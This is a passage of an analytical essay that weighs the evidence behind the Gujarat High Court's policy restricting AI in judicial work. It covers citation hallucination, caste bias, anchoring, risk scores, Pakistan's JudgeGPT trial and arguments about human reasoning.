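Some models give inconsistent answers to the same legal question. Posner and Saran cite an experiment by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 had to pick which side should win in a series of hypothetical disputes. Some of the models gave unstable answers to up to half of the questions when asked again in identical words, even with the randomness setting at zero. Those models all date from 2024, and GPT-5 gave the same answer every time in the accident case. Still, a court that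 wanted consistency would have to test the specific model it planned to use.

### Finding the law

The High Court's concern about fabricated authorities is better supported, though the figures usually quoted are old. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) repeats the findings that commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries and general-purpose models on at least 58%. Both figures come from tests of systems available in 2024 or earlier, so neither is a fair rate for today's tools. Retrieving real legal documents before answering evidently did not stop the commercial tools from getting the law wrong.

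More recently, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on 92 legal drafting prompts and found that the share of citations that were hallucinated was no longer falling consistently from one generation to the next. GPT-5.1 hallucinated a larger share of its citations than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in a thousand such comparisons.

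The result casts doubt on the common assumption that each new model invents less. But it covers only one company's models, and GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, so the models lawyers use at the end of 2026 could be better or worse. The result also seems to conflict with Damien Charlotin's view that better AI tools explain most of the recent fall in court cases about false citations. Both could be right if the tools have improved because of software that looks up each case, while the underlying models have improved little.

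Lawyers also make citation errors without chatbots. The same researchers built an AI agent to check citations, and it found several errors in briefs filed in US state supreme courts before language models were available.

Counting only invented cases also misses citations to real sources that don't support the claim, as in the Surat diamond case. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should count these failures too. A model may cite a dissenting opinion or a blog post as though it had the weight of a binding statute.

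### Indian law and Indian languages

*Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) compared how chatbots and a human expert handled a request for at least five relevant Indian cases on a legal issue. Only the chatbots invented cases. One explanation the paper suggests for its results is that models do worse on Indian law because they have learned mostly from Western legal texts.

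Models do much better on Indian law exams. Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Court-Ready?*, tested leading models on the objective papers from India's main public law exams. The models consistently passed and often matched or beat recent top scorers. The researchers also used long-form questions from the exam that lawyers take to become Advocates-on-Record, who can file cases in the Supreme Court. Lawyers graded the answers without knowing which came from a model, and no model beat the top human candidate. The graders criticised the models' handling of procedure and format, their poor use of authorities, and a style and structure that didn't suit the court.

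A model could write worse answers than the best candidate and still write better ones than most practising lawyers. The researchers all work at Adalat AI, whose transcription tool Kerala's trial courts use, so they have an interest in courts adopting AI. That makes their unfavourable result on long answers more credible.

Changes in Indian law could also cause models to make mistakes. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) examines whether leading models show an "inertia of confidence", staying confident in old precedents after parliament has changed the law. One of its examples is the Specific Relief Act, which parliament amended in 2018. Before the amendment, a court had wide discretion to award money instead of ordering a seller to complete a sale. Now it must normally order the sale. A model that relied on the older rulings could cite real cases and describe them correctly but still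 give the judge the wrong law.

The check in clause 10(1) of the Policy might not catch this, because the full text of an old judgment won't mention a later amendment. The instructions Gujarat's tax department issued in August 2026 are better on this point because they require officers to check that a judgment is still good law.

Some Indian systems are good at predicting how courts will rule. According to *Falkor-IRAC* (2026), INLegalLlama, a model with extra training on Indian legal documents, predicts judgments with an F1 score of about 90%. F1 penalises both false predictions and missed ones. But neither INLegalLlama nor competing systems check whether their reasoning rests on real precedents. A program can also predict well by learning which kinds of appeal usually fail, and a judge shouldn't dismiss an appeal just because similar ones usually fail.

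The best-known evidence on AI translation is an anecdote that Justice K.V. Viswanathan of the Supreme Court told at an arbitration event in Gujarat in 2026, as reported in Bar and Bench's *'Leave granted' became 'Chutti swikriti'* (2026). His first Supreme Court judgment opened with "leave granted", meaning that the court had agreed to hear a full appeal. An AI tool translated this into a Hindi phrase that an employer might use to approve a day off. The mistake is weak evidence about 2026 models, because Bar and Bench's *Flip side of AI translation?* already included a Supreme Court judge's account of it by August 2025.

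The example shows a weakness in clause 10(4), which requires a person competent in the source language to verify a machine translation. Here the source language was English and the error was in the Hindi, so a checker who read only English would have missed it. The mistake was also unusually easy for a Hindi reader to spot. A dropped "not" in a witness statement would be harder to catch, because the sentence would still make sense while meaning the opposite.

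Courts already use machine translation on a large scale. The Allahabad High Court had made 100,000 judgments available in Hindi with AI assistance by October 2026, according to LiveLaw's *Allahabad High Court Makes 1 Lakh Judgments Available In Hindi* (2026), but that figure doesn't show how accurate the translations are. *Inspect India Evals* (2026), a set of tests from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, includes a knowledge test in 16 Indian languages. But the ministry ran its tests on five fairly small models that anyone can download, not on the leading ones, and a test of general knowledge is a poor measure of legal translation. *Falkor-IRAC* mentions a more suitable collection, MILPaC, which contains parallel legal texts in English and nine Indian languages. A researcher could use it to compare a current model's translations with existing ones.

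### Caste, religion and gender

Clause 3.5 warns that AI may encode caste, religious, gender and other biases. There is direct Indian evidence of caste stereotypes, at least. *FairI Tales* (2025) found that the models it tested were consistently negative towards Dalits, whom Hindu society long treated as untouchable, and towards Chamars, one of the Dalit castes. They were positive towards Brahmins, traditionally the highest caste. They were also negative towards tribal groups and people from some poorer regions, such as Bihar and Jharkhand. Among religious groups, however, the larger ones tended to fare worse than smaller ones such as Buddhists and Jains.

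A model that reproduces stereotypes does not necessarily make biased decisions. The closest Indian evidence on decisions comes from hiring, and *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes it as thin and mixed. Zaveri and Shah (2025) found that models shortlisted candidates with dominant-caste names more often. Rao and colleagues (2025) swapped names that signalled gender, caste or region in Indian interview transcripts and detected no significant effect.

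The way researchers ask the question may explain some of this disagreement. *Can AI Judge You?* cites Vohra and Ravikiran's (2026) audit of hiring, lending and medical triage, in which the order of the options mattered about as much as the demographic differences the audit was measuring. In a lawsuit, a similar effect could help whichever side's arguments came first in the file.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable audit of AI bail recommendations in India. It would be fairly easy for researchers to take several hundred bail applications, change only the surname, which in India often signals caste or religion, and compare the AI's recommendations. Without such a test, the worry about bail rests mainly on expert opinion. One expert, Ambastha, told the German broadcaster DW that a model trained on discriminatory records will absorb the discrimination and present its output as objective,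 a prediction that is plausible but untested.

Judges also consider factors the law tells them to ignore, as the war crimes experiment showed. Posner and Saran describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues of bail in New York, where state law told judges to consider only whether a defendant might flee. A statistical program, not a chatbot, predicted flight much better than the judges did, and the researchers estimated that using it could cut jailing rates by 41.9% with no increase in crime. The judges did worse partly because many also considered public safety and the seriousness of the offence.

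Posner and Saran suggest that this may have usefully corrected a narrow law. Indian judges legitimately weigh several such factors, so a program that predicts only whether a defendant will flee would settle less of the decision in Gujarat than in New York. All these results on bias and inconsistency in real courts come from American judges, so they don't show how biased or inconsistent Gujarat's judges are.

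If every court in Gujarat used the same AI program, a bias against Dalit applicants would appear in every district, while a prejudiced judge affects one courtroom. But the High Court could measure the program's bias by running one application a thousand times under different surnames, which it can't do with a judge.

### Which of the Policy's claims are out of date?

Of the three faults that clause 3.3 lists, fabrication is supported by the strongest evidence. That evidence extends to a model from late 2025, and courts were still finding new invented precedents throughout 2026. The High Court was right to require checks on every citation, but the 2024 rates are not a reliable guide to how often a current tool will fail.

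Current AI is still inaccurate at legal research, and probably at long answers on Indian law, where the best available test is from 2025. But the best models can now accurately apply a clear rule to settled facts, at least on the one such problem that researchers have tested carefully. The High Court would need a reason other than error to keep AI away from that task.

The claim of bias is plausible but unproven for the models a Gujarat judge might use today. The Indian findings come from 2025 tests or from small models, and none measured a court decision. The warning in clause 3.5 is a sensible precaution, since it states only that AI systems "may" carry such biases.

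The Policy's introduction also warns of "unverifiable outputs". A judge can check a model's citations and logic, and Posner and Saran found GPT-5's short opinions clear and accurate in every run. But a judge can't check whether the stated reasons actually produced the answer, a problem Posner also raised in his lecture. Human judgments have the same weakness. The judges in the war crimes experiment were more lenient towards the remorseful defendant, but none mentioned sympathy in their reasons.

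## What happens when judges work with AI?

Clause 8(4) of the Policy bans AI-composed judgments "even if subsequently reviewed by a judge". If judges reliably caught AI's mistakes, the ban would be hard to justify on grounds of accuracy, because a reviewed draft would be as sound as one the judge had written and would probably take less time. In experiments, people working with AI catch most of its mistakes but miss some. None of these experiments seems to have tested a judge reviewing a complete AI-written judgment, which is what the clause forbids.

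### Why review might fail

Automation bias, which Chief Justice Agarwal described in her May speech, leads people to check automated output too little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people had to correct AI suggestions on a labelling task. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion when fixing it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Effort matters a great deal in drafting judgments, because a judge who rejects an AI draft has to write a new one. The bias also varies with how accountable people are, according to the same report. A judge who answers personally for every line, as clause 11 requires, has more reason to look closely than someone labelling data.

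Careful checking may not be enough, because people tend to be pulled towards the first answer they see, a bias called anchoring. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which judges set compensation for a serious injury. Half of them first ruled on a request to dismiss the case on the ground that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. That figure was irrelevant to the injury, but these judges awarded $882,000 on average, while the others awarded $1,249,000.

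*The debiasing paradox* reports that a dice roll has shifted judges' sentences. It also cites an analysis of 45 legal experiments, in which relevant anchors had larger effects than irrelevant ones. An AI draft that proposes four years in prison is a highly relevant anchor. A judge could verify every fact and citation in it and still impose a sentence closer to four years than they would have chosen alone.

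Judges already face anchors, such as when a prosecutor asks for ten years and the defence for two. Those demands pull in opposite directions, and the judge knows that each comes from an interested party. A draft from the court's own software would look neutral and have no opposing anchor to offset it, and people give more weight to anchors they consider legitimate.

A judge can reduce the problem by deciding the case before asking AI for a draft. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reported that Judge Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has reached his decision, in areas of law he knows well. This should protect the result from anchoring, although the draft could still include reasons he never had. Clause 8(4) would forbid this practice too, because the program composes the text.

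A court can't take public confidence as a sign that its judges are reading AI drafts properly, because the public may not notice if they aren't. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (2026), Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a person's, but even minimal human review of the algorithm's recommendation closed the gap, though for some groups it only narrowed it.

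### Judges and risk scores

American judges have worked with machine advice for years, mostly scores that predict whether a defendant will miss court or reoffend. Simple statistical formulas, not language models, produce most of these scores.

The best test took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge at a bail hearing either releases the arrested person on a signed promise or requires a cash deposit. A formula recommends one or the other, based on the person's age and criminal history and on local policy. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the recommendation. In the 1,891 cases they analysed, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation about 30% of the time when the judge had not seen it and about 25% of the time when the judge had. On balance, seeing the recommendation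 changed about one decision in 18.

It did not make those decisions more accurate. The formula was too harsh, often recommending cash bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. In the trial, when the formula recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 52% after seeing it. So the harsh recommendations had some influence, but the judge still rejected nearly half of them.

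Other field studies had similar results. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research and concluded that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Judges often override the scores, and the review found no sign of over-reliance. In Virginia, the influence of sentencing recommendations fell over time. This decline is the strongest evidence against the High Court's prediction of gradual over-reliance, since judges may learn to distrust a tool as they grow used to it.

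However, whether overriding the machine improves a decision appears to depend on the judge. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of more than 50,000 convictions, which found that Virginia's AI recommendations led to much less jail time for low-risk offenders but that racial bias persisted. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite other research on the same system, in which judges who departed from the advice tended to give Black offenders longer sentences. They also describe a study of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, even though such addresses did little to predict misconduct.

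These findings are only a partial answer to clause 8(4), because judges who resist risk scores might still accept a judgment drafted by AI. A judge can ignore a score without any extra work, but a draft includes reasons that may persuade the judge and finished prose that would take hours to replace.

### Checking a file with AI

A Stanford experiment comes closer to ordinary court work. It concerned default judgments, which courts give to a plaintiff whose opponent never responds. The Los Angeles court receives as many as 30,000 requests for them a year in debt cases, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the debt collector. They found that the plaintiff should have lost outright in 4% of the cases and been awarded less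 in 10%.

The researchers built an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, that checks seven legal requirements. For each one, it recommends an answer and quotes the relevant passage from the file. They gave 66 law students 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without.

Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took 26% less time per requirement. Accuracy rose most, from 78% to 88%, on the date of the last payment, which determines whether the debt is too old to sue over. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but the gains outweighed these losses.

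The quotations probably explain much of the success. A reviewer can check a quoted date in seconds, but finding it in a 55-page file takes much longer. But a judge would have to reread the testimony to check an AI draft's claim that a witness was evasive. The experiment is therefore good evidence for using AI to point to facts, but only weakly supports using it to write judgments.

Clause 8(3) of the Policy forbids using AI to organise or evaluate proof, so a Gujarat court couldn't use such an assistant, even though this is one of the few uses of AI in courts that a controlled experiment supports. The experiment also found that, without AI, the Los Angeles court had rejected none of a random sample of 92 requests, although six had defects serious enough to rule out judgment. The High Court compares AI with an attentive human mind, but a judge with four minutes may not be able to give a request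 that much attention.

The students had up to ten minutes per case and an explicit checklist, so results in a real courthouse could differ. With less time, unaided reviewers would probably do worse, but reviewers with the assistant might also check its answers less.

### Drafting with AI

Several trials with law students have tested AI on legal writing. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently. Two newer tools did better in a later trial, described in AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026), where productivity rose by 38% to 140% on five of six tasks. One tool, which retrieved legal sources before answering, led to about as many false citations as working without AI. The other, OpenAI's o1-preview, produced deeper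 analysis but added false citations.

AI summaries, which the Policy restricts heavily, have a mixed record. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) gave 206 law students legal complaints with either AI summaries or AI highlighting. According to Worledge and colleagues' account of the results, highlighting cut the students' time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. If these results are typical, Gujarat's judges lose little from the ban on summarising testimony. They may lose more from the ban on sorting evidence, which probably covers highlighting too.

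At the University of Minnesota, about 100 law students analysed a client's problem and wrote a memo. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports that students who used AI to draw together the legal sources did that task 50% to 70% better. They then had to write the analysis without AI, and still outperformed the students who had never used it. This result counts most against the Policy, because the High Court fears "less use of human mind", but an experiment lasting a few tasks can't show how ten years of reliance would affect a judge.

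At the end of the trial, all the students used AI to revise their memos. Weak drafts often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse. Clause 7.3 allows similar polishing of a judge's own draft, though revision was the stage of this trial where AI made work worse. The students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to the blog Midwest Frontier AI. Newer models may revise better.

### The trial in Pakistan

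The largest experiment with sitting judges took place in Pakistan, whose courts resemble India's more than America's do. India and Pakistan both inherited the common law and much of their court procedure from British rule, and most pending cases in both countries are in overloaded trial courts. For *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash worked with the Pakistani judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It searches more than 128,000 rulings and 943 statutes and links its answers to the passages it finds.

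The researchers randomly divided 1,559 trial judges, about half the national total, into three groups:

- 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and a course of six 90-minute lectures on how to use it.
- 180 judges received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology.
- 182 judges took the general course and did not receive JudgeGPT.

The JudgeGPT course greatly increased judges' use of the tool. Judges who took the course sent JudgeGPT about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 for those who took only the general course.

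In a district with the median share of trained judges, about one in five, the tool and its course led to an estimated 1,848 extra resolved cases a year, a rise of 6.3%. Appeals per resolved case fell by less than 1%, so judges do not seem to have worked faster by making decisions that people were more likely to appeal.

The 6.3% figure is less certain than the trial's size suggests. Pakistan publishes case figures by district, not by judge, so the researchers compared districts with more trained judges in 2024 to districts with fewer. The judges in the other two groups did not start their courses until February 2025, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the course, which also offered certificates and, for the most engaged 1%, an invitation to a symposium in Zurich.

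The figure also looks high for such light use. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole increase, each of them must have resolved about 30% more cases, or roughly 35 a month on top of the trial average of 115. The trained judges sent JudgeGPT only about 23 prompts a month. It is hard to believe that these led to 35 extra decisions, although a few well-chosen prompts could save hours on a difficult judgment and free the judge for routine cases. The trained judges also did not report spending less time on legal research. The true effect is probably positive but smaller.

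The evidence on quality is encouraging but indirect. The researchers had a GPT model compare rulings that each judge wrote before and after the training. The model rated the later ruling better about 59% of the time for judges who took the JudgeGPT course and 42% for those without the tool. Two Pakistani lawyers who judged a sample agreed with the model about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. But a GPT model may give higher ratings to prose that another GPT model helped to write. Appeal courts will provide a better test when they uphold or reverse the decisions, but that could take years. Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) points out that the researchers do not report how often JudgeGPT hallucinated.

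For Gujarat, the most useful data may be the record of what the judges asked for.

| What judges wanted from JudgeGPT | Share of prompts | Position under the Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations of law, procedure or legal concepts | Nearly 60% | Mostly allowed as research, 7.2 |
| Writing, editing or formatting to carry out the judge's own decision | About 20% | Editing allowed within limits, 7.3; composing a judgment forbidden, 8(4) |
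| A view on the right decision, or reasoning or an order written with little input from the judge | About 20% | Forbidden, 8(1) and 8(4) |

The last row supports the High Court. These judges knew that researchers were studying the programme, and both courses covered legal ethics and the limits of AI. Yet about one prompt in five asked the AI to do the core of a judge's job. Mehmood and colleagues do not show how often the judges adopted the answers or how carefully they checked them first, and both are needed to assess clause 8(4).

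The first row suggests that Gujarat might lose less of the benefit of AI under the ban than the headline figure implies. Most of what the Pakistani judges did would be lawful there, provided they kept case details out of public tools. The JudgeGPT course shifted use towards improving text, which clause 7.3 permits, and towards summaries, which the Policy allows for legal research but not for testimony. Once the High Court approves a tool, a Gujarat judge with similar training could probably get much of the same benefit without breaking clause 8.

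### How many judges already use AI?

The best survey of judges' AI use covers US federal judges. Researchers contacted 502 randomly chosen judges in late 2025 and 112 replied, according to LawNext. Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) reported that more than 60% of respondents had used AI in their judicial work at least once, but only 22.4% used it weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use. The survey paper, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), found that about a third let their staff use AI and a quarter had no official policy on it.

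Almost four in five judges did not reply, so these figures could be much too high or much too low. Judges interested in AI may have been more willing to answer, while those using it against their court's rules had a reason not to.

The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* draws on interviews in late 2025 with 13 US judges who were early adopters of AI. They mostly valued it for administrative work, such as planning training events and writing speeches, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. Some also used it to summarise long filings or draft written work.

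Use may be more common among trial judges in South Asia. Only about a quarter of the judges in the Pakistani trial were familiar with chatbots at the start. In a survey about three months after their course on law and technology, 55% of those who never received JudgeGPT said they frequently used generative AI. They had all volunteered for the course, so the rate among other judges is probably lower. But if Gujarat's judges took up AI anywhere near as fast, many of them were already using it regularly when the High Court adopted its policy.

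### How much delay could AI drafting remove?

The national totals of 58 million pending cases and more than 7,300 trial-court vacancies don't show how many of each are in Gujarat, or how many cases are waiting for a judge to write a ruling. A program that drafts judgments can help only by reducing the time judges spend writing, which they could then use for other work.

In a dispute over farmland, the court must first formally deliver the claim to the defendants, one of whom may have moved to another state. The judge may then adjourn hearings because a lawyer is ill or a witness fails to appear. If the judge is transferred, the post may stay empty for months. The judgment is written only after the evidence and arguments are complete. Drafting software could shorten this last stage from weeks to days, but it would not reduce the earlier delays.

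Drafting help could partly make up for vacancies, because the remaining judges could handle more cases. Judges in the Pakistani trial spent about 16 hours a week on legal research and writing judgments. If AI cut that by 26%, the saving in the Los Angeles experiment, each judge would gain about four hours a week. Judges could spend that time in court, but cases would move faster only if lawyers and witnesses were ready.

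The Pakistani estimate implies a much larger benefit. India has roughly 20,000 serving trial judges, and if each resolved 30% more cases, the effect would be like appointing 6,000 more, which would nearly make up for all the vacancies. A more cautious 5% would be like appointing 1,000, which is still worthwhile because software costs far less than judges. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that JudgeGPT saves at least $10 in judicial salaries for every dollar spent on it, though this depends on their estimate of the extra cases resolved.

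The ban puts only part of that benefit at risk, because courts in Gujarat may still use AI for research, translation and transcription. Transcription may save more court time than drafting because it speeds up the hearing. Adalat AI's transcription tool, which Kerala's trial courts must use for testimony, is the obvious one to measure, but no independent trial seems to show how many hours it saves or whether courts that use it finish cases sooner.

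Almost none of the other research covers Indian judges either. The nearest Indian experiment, *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*, had 50 law students assess answers to a problem about a diner who finds an insect in her drink. The students assessed finished answers, so the experiment can't show how a judge's work changes with AI. The results from Pakistan don't automatically apply to Gujarat, because JudgeGPT searched Pakistani law and much of the trial-court record in Gujarat is in Gujarati. A tool that saves a judge four hours a week in English might save far less if someone first has to translate the file and check the translation.

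## Must a judgment be reasoned by a person?

The Policy claims that judging belongs to the human mind (clause 1.2, as reprinted by TaxGuru). That claim would stand even if AI never made a mistake, but it could justify very different bans. A court could forbid AI only from deciding cases, or also from drafting judgments after the judge has decided. Or it could forbid only AI use that it doesn't disclose to the parties. The Policy forbids using AI to decide cases or draft judgments, but doesn't require anyone to tell the parties when a judge has used AI.

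### Judging the opinion, not the judge

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Eugene Volokh (2019) rejects the principle that a judgment must be reasoned by a person. He proposes a test named after John Henry, the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten ordinary judges write opinions in the same ten cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote them. If the program persuades the panel at least as often as the average judge does, Volokh would accept it as a judge, however it produces its text.

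He would give the program more authority in stages. It would first draft opinions on a judge's instructions, then propose results, and decide cases itself only once judges almost never needed to correct it. Law firms do something similar when they make an associate a partner and stop reviewing every brief.

Volokh chose persuasion as the standard because experts often disagree about which answer is correct. Its weakness is that an opinion can persuade by leaving out an awkward fact. Volokh expects a panel of retired judges to resist manipulation, but their experience is little help against an omission if they see only the opinion. He would test fact-finding separately, using recorded testimony where the organisers already know who lied. Nobody seems to have run either test on Indian trial work. Juvekar and colleagues' blind grading of exam answers came close, but it compared the models with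 the best human candidate, whereas Volokh's standard is the average one.

In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (2026), Jack Kieffaber argues that textualists, who want judges to follow the words of a statute, should welcome AI judges. He imagines a country whose official model decides cases and also gives advisory opinions beforehand. A farmer could learn how the court would treat a lease before signing it, which no Indian trial judge can offer. The argument applies less well to bail, where the statute often gives the judge discretion.

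In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq (2020) finds that neither accuracy, the person's interest in taking part, the state's duty to act on reasons nor the wider effects on society justifies a general right to have a human decide. He would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". If a bail program is well calibrated, about 20% of the people it gives a 20% chance of absconding will abscond, but a judgment about who owns a field contains no probability that can be checked this way. Huq wrote before generative AI and had high-volume predictions in mind, and he excludes many of the questions that trials resolve.

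Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already provides a version of this right by letting people refuse some decisions that a machine makes alone. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the right "has failed on all counts", including protecting dignity, and wants the law to foster human agency in other ways.

These criticisms only partly apply to Gujarat, because the Policy gives litigants no right to a human judge. It sets rules for how judges do their job, and a court can have good reasons to set such rules even if no litigant could demand them.

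### May a judge hand over the work?

The legal argument for the ban starts with Article 233 of the Constitution, under which the Governor appoints persons as district judges. Indian courts have long held that someone with judicial power must exercise it personally unless the law allows otherwise. In *Gullapalli Nageswara Rao* (1959), one official heard the objections to a plan to nationalise bus routes, and the chief minister decided on them. The Supreme Court held that if one person hears and another decides, the hearing becomes an "empty formality". A judge who heard a bail application but let a program rule on it would make the same mistake.

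Volokh concedes that, on his reading, the US Constitution also assumes human judges, who take an oath and draw a salary, so replacing them would need an amendment. But he regards the oath and the judge's sense of responsibility as means to sound and fair decisions. That is an argument for changing the law, which a High Court can't do by policy. Non-delegation therefore justifies the ban on AI deciding cases while the present law lasts.

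This argument is weaker against AI drafting because Indian procedure doesn't require judges to compose every word. A criminal judge who hasn't written a judgment by hand must sign every page. A civil judge can pronounce a judgment that a predecessor wrote but never delivered. Although the predecessor was also a judge, the judge who pronounces the text is not its author.

Reviewing a draft can also become an empty formality. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to use AI for rulings on unemployment benefits. The tool would read the hearing transcript and documents and recommend a result, and a human referee would sign or revise the decision. The aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. The referee would formally make the decision, but nobody can read a long transcript in five minutes, so the referee would mostly be approving the program's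 account of the evidence. If Gujarat's judges worked at that speed, the court would need to restrict AI drafts to ensure that a person was still deciding the case.

### Law clerks already draft judgments

Many judges sign text that somebody else wrote. Volokh describes American staff attorneys who write an opinion from a judge's short outline, and others who recommend a result before the judge has read the lawyers' briefs. In some simple appeals, the staff attorney gives a panel of judges a draft decision. If these practices are acceptable, a ban on AI drafting needs a reason that doesn't apply equally to drafting by court staff.

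The Policy has no rule against a research assistant drafting a judgment without AI. Such a draft meets Clause 1.2's requirement of a human mind, but the principle of non-delegation requires that mind to be the judge's. Under that principle, a research assistant's draft is as objectionable as a chatbot's, and whether a judgment is acceptable depends on how much thinking the judge did.

Clerks and chatbots differ in practical ways. A judge gets to know a clerk's weaknesses and can ask why the draft doesn't mention the fourteen months an applicant has spent in jail. The clerk can remember the reason or admit to having missed the point. A chatbot will also answer, but its answer may be new, plausible text rather than an account of what happened. A clerk can also lose a job for being careless. These differences justify checking AI drafts more closely, but they hardly justify an absolute ban, since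 clerks make serious mistakes as well. Nobody had properly checked the work of the intern and the clerk behind the two withdrawn American orders.

Comparing AI to law clerks also raises a question of fairness between judges. High Court judges in India commonly have law clerks, while trial judges usually have a stenographer, so a ban on AI drafting burdens trial judges much more. But the comparison doesn't support letting AI decide cases, because a judge may not let a clerk decide them either.

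### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Indian law requires reasons for most judgments. Under the Code of Civil Procedure, a judgment must set out the points in dispute, the decision on them and the reasons for it. The code makes an exception for small-causes courts, which hear minor claims and need only give the points and the decision. A criminal judgment must also give reasons, including for the sentence, and a death sentence requires "special reasons". The loser can use the reasons to judge whether an appeal is worth bringing, and the higher court can examine them. A higher court may set aside an order that shows no "application of mind", the Indian term for actually considering the case.

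This duty requires more than plausible paragraphs. In *Kranti Associates v. Masood Ahmed Khan* (2010), the Supreme Court said that "rubber-stamp reasons" are not valid decision-making, and that judges should be candid about how they decide. In 2021 it criticised the Orissa High Court for a ruling that copied much of a tribunal's order and added little reasoning. Neither ruling requires a judge to write every sentence, but a judge who signs an AI draft without thinking it through would plainly fall short of the standard in both.

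In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues that an AI judge would fail this standard even if it always reached the result a good judge would, because its answer would come from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. Suppose a program refuses a truck driver bail and writes that he might threaten witnesses. On this view, the program wrote that sentence because similar sentences follow similar files. The driver's lawyer could disprove the threat on appeal without addressing what caused the refusal.

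The best reply is that judges don't always know their own reasons. Volokh points out that people often react first and explain afterwards, especially when they decide whether to believe a witness. The judges who were lenient to the remorseful general in the war crimes experiment never mentioned sympathy. Volokh would therefore have a program pick the result it can defend most persuasively, and he accepts that its opinion wouldn't be a true account of how it reached that result. Huq adds that courts often act without giving reasons, as when a trial judge overrules an objection. The Supreme Court of India dismisses many petitions in a single line.

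This reply shows that judges often fall short of the standard, but not that the standard is worthless. A judge can at least try to meet it by striking out any reason that played no part in the decision. Volokh would condemn a judge who ruled to please the voters but gave a different reason in the judgment, so he evidently thinks a human judge's real reasons matter.

For drafting, this argument depends on who supplies the reasons. If a judge lists their reasons and a program turns the list into prose, the order still gives the judge's real reasons. If the judge types only "refuse bail" and asks for an order, the program has to supply the reasons, and the judge can only agree with them afterwards. The need for real reasons therefore supports banning the second use but not the first, although clause 8(4) covers both.

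### Who answers to the parties?

A program can't lose its post, apologise or feel ashamed of a bad ruling, which is a good reason not to let it decide cases alone. This is a weak reason to ban AI drafts, though, because clause 11 already makes the judge responsible for the whole text.

The parties may also want to be heard, as well as to have someone to blame. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) recounts the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's view that adjudication is distinctive because the people affected take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments for a decision in their favour. On this view, somebody has to be open to those arguments, and a judge who signs an AI draft after a quick look hasn't really listened to them.

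The same concern applies after the judgment, because in India a party who finds an obvious mistake can ask the court to review its own decision, and the application normally goes back to the same judge. A judge who worked through the evidence can say whether leaving out a sale deed was deliberate, while one who adopted a program's account of the evidence may have to start again.

Huq tests the value of human review with the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when a conscientious official looked into it. Huq accepts that the case is troubling but doubts that a right to human review would reduce errors overall. He argues that officials would also reverse correct results, and that people with money or education would probably appeal more. He cites studies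 in which probation officers made risk predictions less accurate by overriding the formula. He would instead audit the program and correct it for everyone.

An audit would help the next applicant, but it might not get Taylor a home. Courts exist partly to correct mistakes in individual cases, and Indian law already accepts the burden of appeals to do so. The probation studies also concern predictions, where a formula has an obvious advantage, so they give little guidance on whether a judge should reopen a finding that a tenant paid the rent in cash.

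The Policy doesn't require disclosure to the parties when a judge uses AI, and answerability is the clearest argument for requiring it. A party can't object to a program's summary of the evidence without knowing that the judge used one. If the parties' ability to respond is what matters, the court should require disclosure even for uses it allows.

### Does bail or sentencing need mercy?

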